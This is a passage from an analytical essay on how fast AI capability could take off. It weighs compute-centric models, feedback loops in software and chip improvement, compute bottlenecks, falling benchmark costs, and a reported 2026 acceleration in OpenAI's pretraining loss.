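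His basic point still holds after these corrections. A trend that depended on constant human speed is poor evidence about a period in which researchers speed up, and that period may have begun. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In an analysis of that report, summarised in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone make each researcher more than twice as productive.

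### Davidson's compute-based model

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) models the link between effective compute and AI ability. In the model, takeoff begins when AI can readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and ends when it can do all of them. Its length is the gap in effective compute between those two points, divided by the speed at which the world crosses it. AI raises that speed as it takes over more tasks, including research. Davidson put the chance that takeoff would last less than three years at about 50%, and the chance that it would last less than one year at about 25%.

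The table is a simplified version without feedback. It uses a 10,000-fold gap, close to Davidson's central guess, and Epoch AI's growth rates for chips and training costs. It assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year, the rate *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates for the efficiency of running models.

| What is growing | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|
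| Chip price-performance only | 1.5-fold | 23 |
| Chips and algorithms | 4.5-fold | 6.2 |
| Chips, algorithms and spending | 16-fold | 3.3 |
| The same, with algorithms improving five times as fast | 1,300-fold | 1.3 |

The hardware trend is the same in every row. That trend alone would take 23 years to cross the gap, but faster algorithmic progress could shorten the takeoff to little more than a year.

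The model is built on the assumption that AI takes over tasks gradually as effective compute grows, so it can't establish that takeoff will be continuous. If a single missing skill were all that kept AI from doing most of the remaining tasks, automation could jump suddenly when AI acquired it.

### Three feedback loops with different delays

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish the ways AI could speed up its own improvement.

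| What AI improves | Effect | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | More ability from existing chips | Experiments and training runs, from days to months |
| Chip design | More computing from each new chip | Testing, manufacturing and installation, often more than a year |
| Chip production | More chips each year | Building factories and their equipment, usually several years |

Software improvements have the shortest delay and need no change in hardware. During a software-driven takeoff, price-performance could stay on trend until long after AI had become far more capable, so smooth hardware data would give little warning. AI-designed chips would affect the trend later, and AI-built factories later still.

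Whether software alone could keep accelerating depends on a quantity that Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, calls $r$. It is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency doubles the research effort. In a simple model, the time needed for the next doubling then changes by a factor of

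$$2^{1/r - 1}$$

Progress accelerates explosively if $r$ is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below 1. For example, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last when $r = 2$, but twice as long when $r = 0.5$.

Past data may overstate $r$, because some algorithms work better at larger scales and companies were scaling up while they measured the gains. In an example with invented numbers, Davidson compares a 2026 model with the computation that 2025 methods would have needed to match it, and gets a 3.3-fold gain. Rerunning the new methods at the old scale cuts the gain to 2.5-fold, or by about a quarter in logarithms. He considers this too small to slow a software explosion much. He may be right if $r$ is well above one, but cutting an estimate of 1.2 by a quarter would bring it down to 0.9, which is below one.

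### Whether limited compute would slow AI research

AI researchers need chips for experiments as well as ideas. Economists often represent this with a formula that combines research labour $L$ and computing power $K$:

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The parameter $\rho$ shows how easily one can replace the other. Suppose AI multiplies research labour a thousandfold while computing power stays the same.

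| $\rho$ | Research speeds up by | Most that unlimited labour could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.8 times | 4 times |
| −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0 | 32 times | No limit |
| 0.2 | 96 times | No limit |

Modest differences in $\rho$ determine whether a thousandfold increase in researchers would cause a short burst of progress or an upheaval, and the evidence can't yet show which to expect. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate whether labour can replace computing power. With one version of their model, they found that it could do so easily. With another, which allowed for the rising cost of experiments at frontier scale, they found that the two had to grow together.

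Those who expect a weak bottleneck point out that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments each year. Abundant researchers could also choose experiments more carefully and catch more mistakes before running them. However, results from small models don't always carry over to large ones. According to Globaia's summary of METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR could not identify an obvious constraint for the coming year in chips, training data or new methods. Outsiders can't check that judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

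### The falling cost of a benchmark score

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. Chips improving at 49% a year would have reduced it only to about 17 cents.

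In logarithmic terms, hardware supplies about a sixth of the overall decline:

$$\frac{\ln 1.49}{\ln 13} = \frac{0.40}{2.56} \approx 0.16$$

The two figures measure different things, so the comparison is rough. Epoch AI's chip figure reflects peak arithmetic speed, while the cost of running a model often depends more on memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, which differ by a factor of 1.8. If chips' value for money also improved by that extra factor, hardware would account for nearly two fifths of the decline.

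The prices of AI services also include profits or losses. Suppose that over three years companies went from earning a 50% margin to selling at half of cost. That alone would cut prices fourfold, and underlying costs would have fallen 8-fold a year instead of 13-fold. *The Price of Progress* tried to remove such effects by looking at open models, which many companies can offer, and by dividing out hardware improvements. Its estimate for algorithms is threefold a year, far below 13-fold but still well above the pace of chips.

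The 13-fold figure tracks the falling price of scores that AI has already reached, so it is better evidence of how fast new abilities spread than of how fast they appear. A takeoff depends on what the best models can do, and *The Price of Progress* finds that running those models has become 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after AI first reaches it, at 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for new abilities until competition removes it.

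### A change of rate in 2026

A more direct test came in November 2026, when Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reported how well 13 of OpenAI's base models predict text. The measure is log-perplexity, or loss, which is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain of METR fitted two straight lines to these losses. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The factor is between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

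Loss falls as far in nine months at the new rate as it did in 5.3 years at the old one, which puts OpenAI about 4.6 years ahead of its earlier trend. If the new rate continued, the lead would pass ten years in late 2027. The fitted lines meet at the break, so they can't show whether there was also a jump there. Nordhaus's regression for the price of computing has the same limitation.

Standard scaling laws treat loss as a minimum plus a term that shrinks as a power of effective compute:

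$$\text{loss} = L_{\min} + A\,E^{-\alpha}$$

The rate at which loss falls is then proportional to the logarithmic growth rate of effective compute, $E$. For loss to fall seven times as fast, that growth rate must be at least seven times as high. If effective compute had been growing by 30% a year, it would now have to grow more than sixfold a year. If it had been tripling every year, it would now have to grow about 2,400-fold a year, which is hard to believe.

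The slower starting point fits what outsiders know about OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and took advantage of a compute overhang. If so, much of the acceleration was catching up, and it should fade. Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change was less clear, as we would expect if part of the break was specific to OpenAI.

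Better chips probably helped, but they can't explain most of the change. Price-performance rose unusually fast between mid-2024 and the end of 2025, but this left buyers with only about 1.6 times as much computing per dollar as steady growth of 49% a year would have.

The sample of test text is also small, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the scores may not account for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it could distort the earlier trend but wouldn't by itself produce a break in 2026.

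### Loss and ability changed pace at different times

Loss leaves out a large part of what makes models capable. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149.

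Those scores appear to come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year. At that pace, the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 would have taken 3.7 years, but OpenAI released the two models 11 months apart. These figures are rough because the size of a point on the index depends on modelling choices. Epoch AI found no acceleration on one of the four measures it checked, a coding test that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools.

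According to Techkoll, the index shows no break in 2026 to match the one in loss. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, which would allow benchmark scores and loss to change pace at different times. Research on open models supports the idea that the two can change separately. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that capability at a given loss still rises about half as fast as the open-model frontier.

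*nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that each company's progress roughly doubled in speed once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and that large-scale reinforcement learning may explain both. If so, Anthropic's later acceleration is weaker evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) finds that Anthropic's scores also fit a jump with its Mythos model followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. Too few scores have been published for anyone outside the company to determine which reading is right.

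AI trends have therefore changed rate at least once, and probably twice, without a comparable change in hardware trends. This is a strong reason not to infer steady AI progress from steady hardware progress. It is weaker evidence that AI progress is discontinuous, since neither change has yet put AI ten years ahead of its earlier trend.

The hardware record still makes it unlikely that a sudden takeoff would come from a large jump in what new chips can do for the same money. The record would matter much more if computing power and research labour were poor substitutes. With $\rho$ at −0.5, even unlimited AI researchers could speed up research only fourfold, and any further acceleration would require more chips. AI companies could help settle how substitutable the two are by publishing how well their newest algorithms perform at last year's scale, as Davidson proposes, and how much research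 slows when they give it fewer chips.
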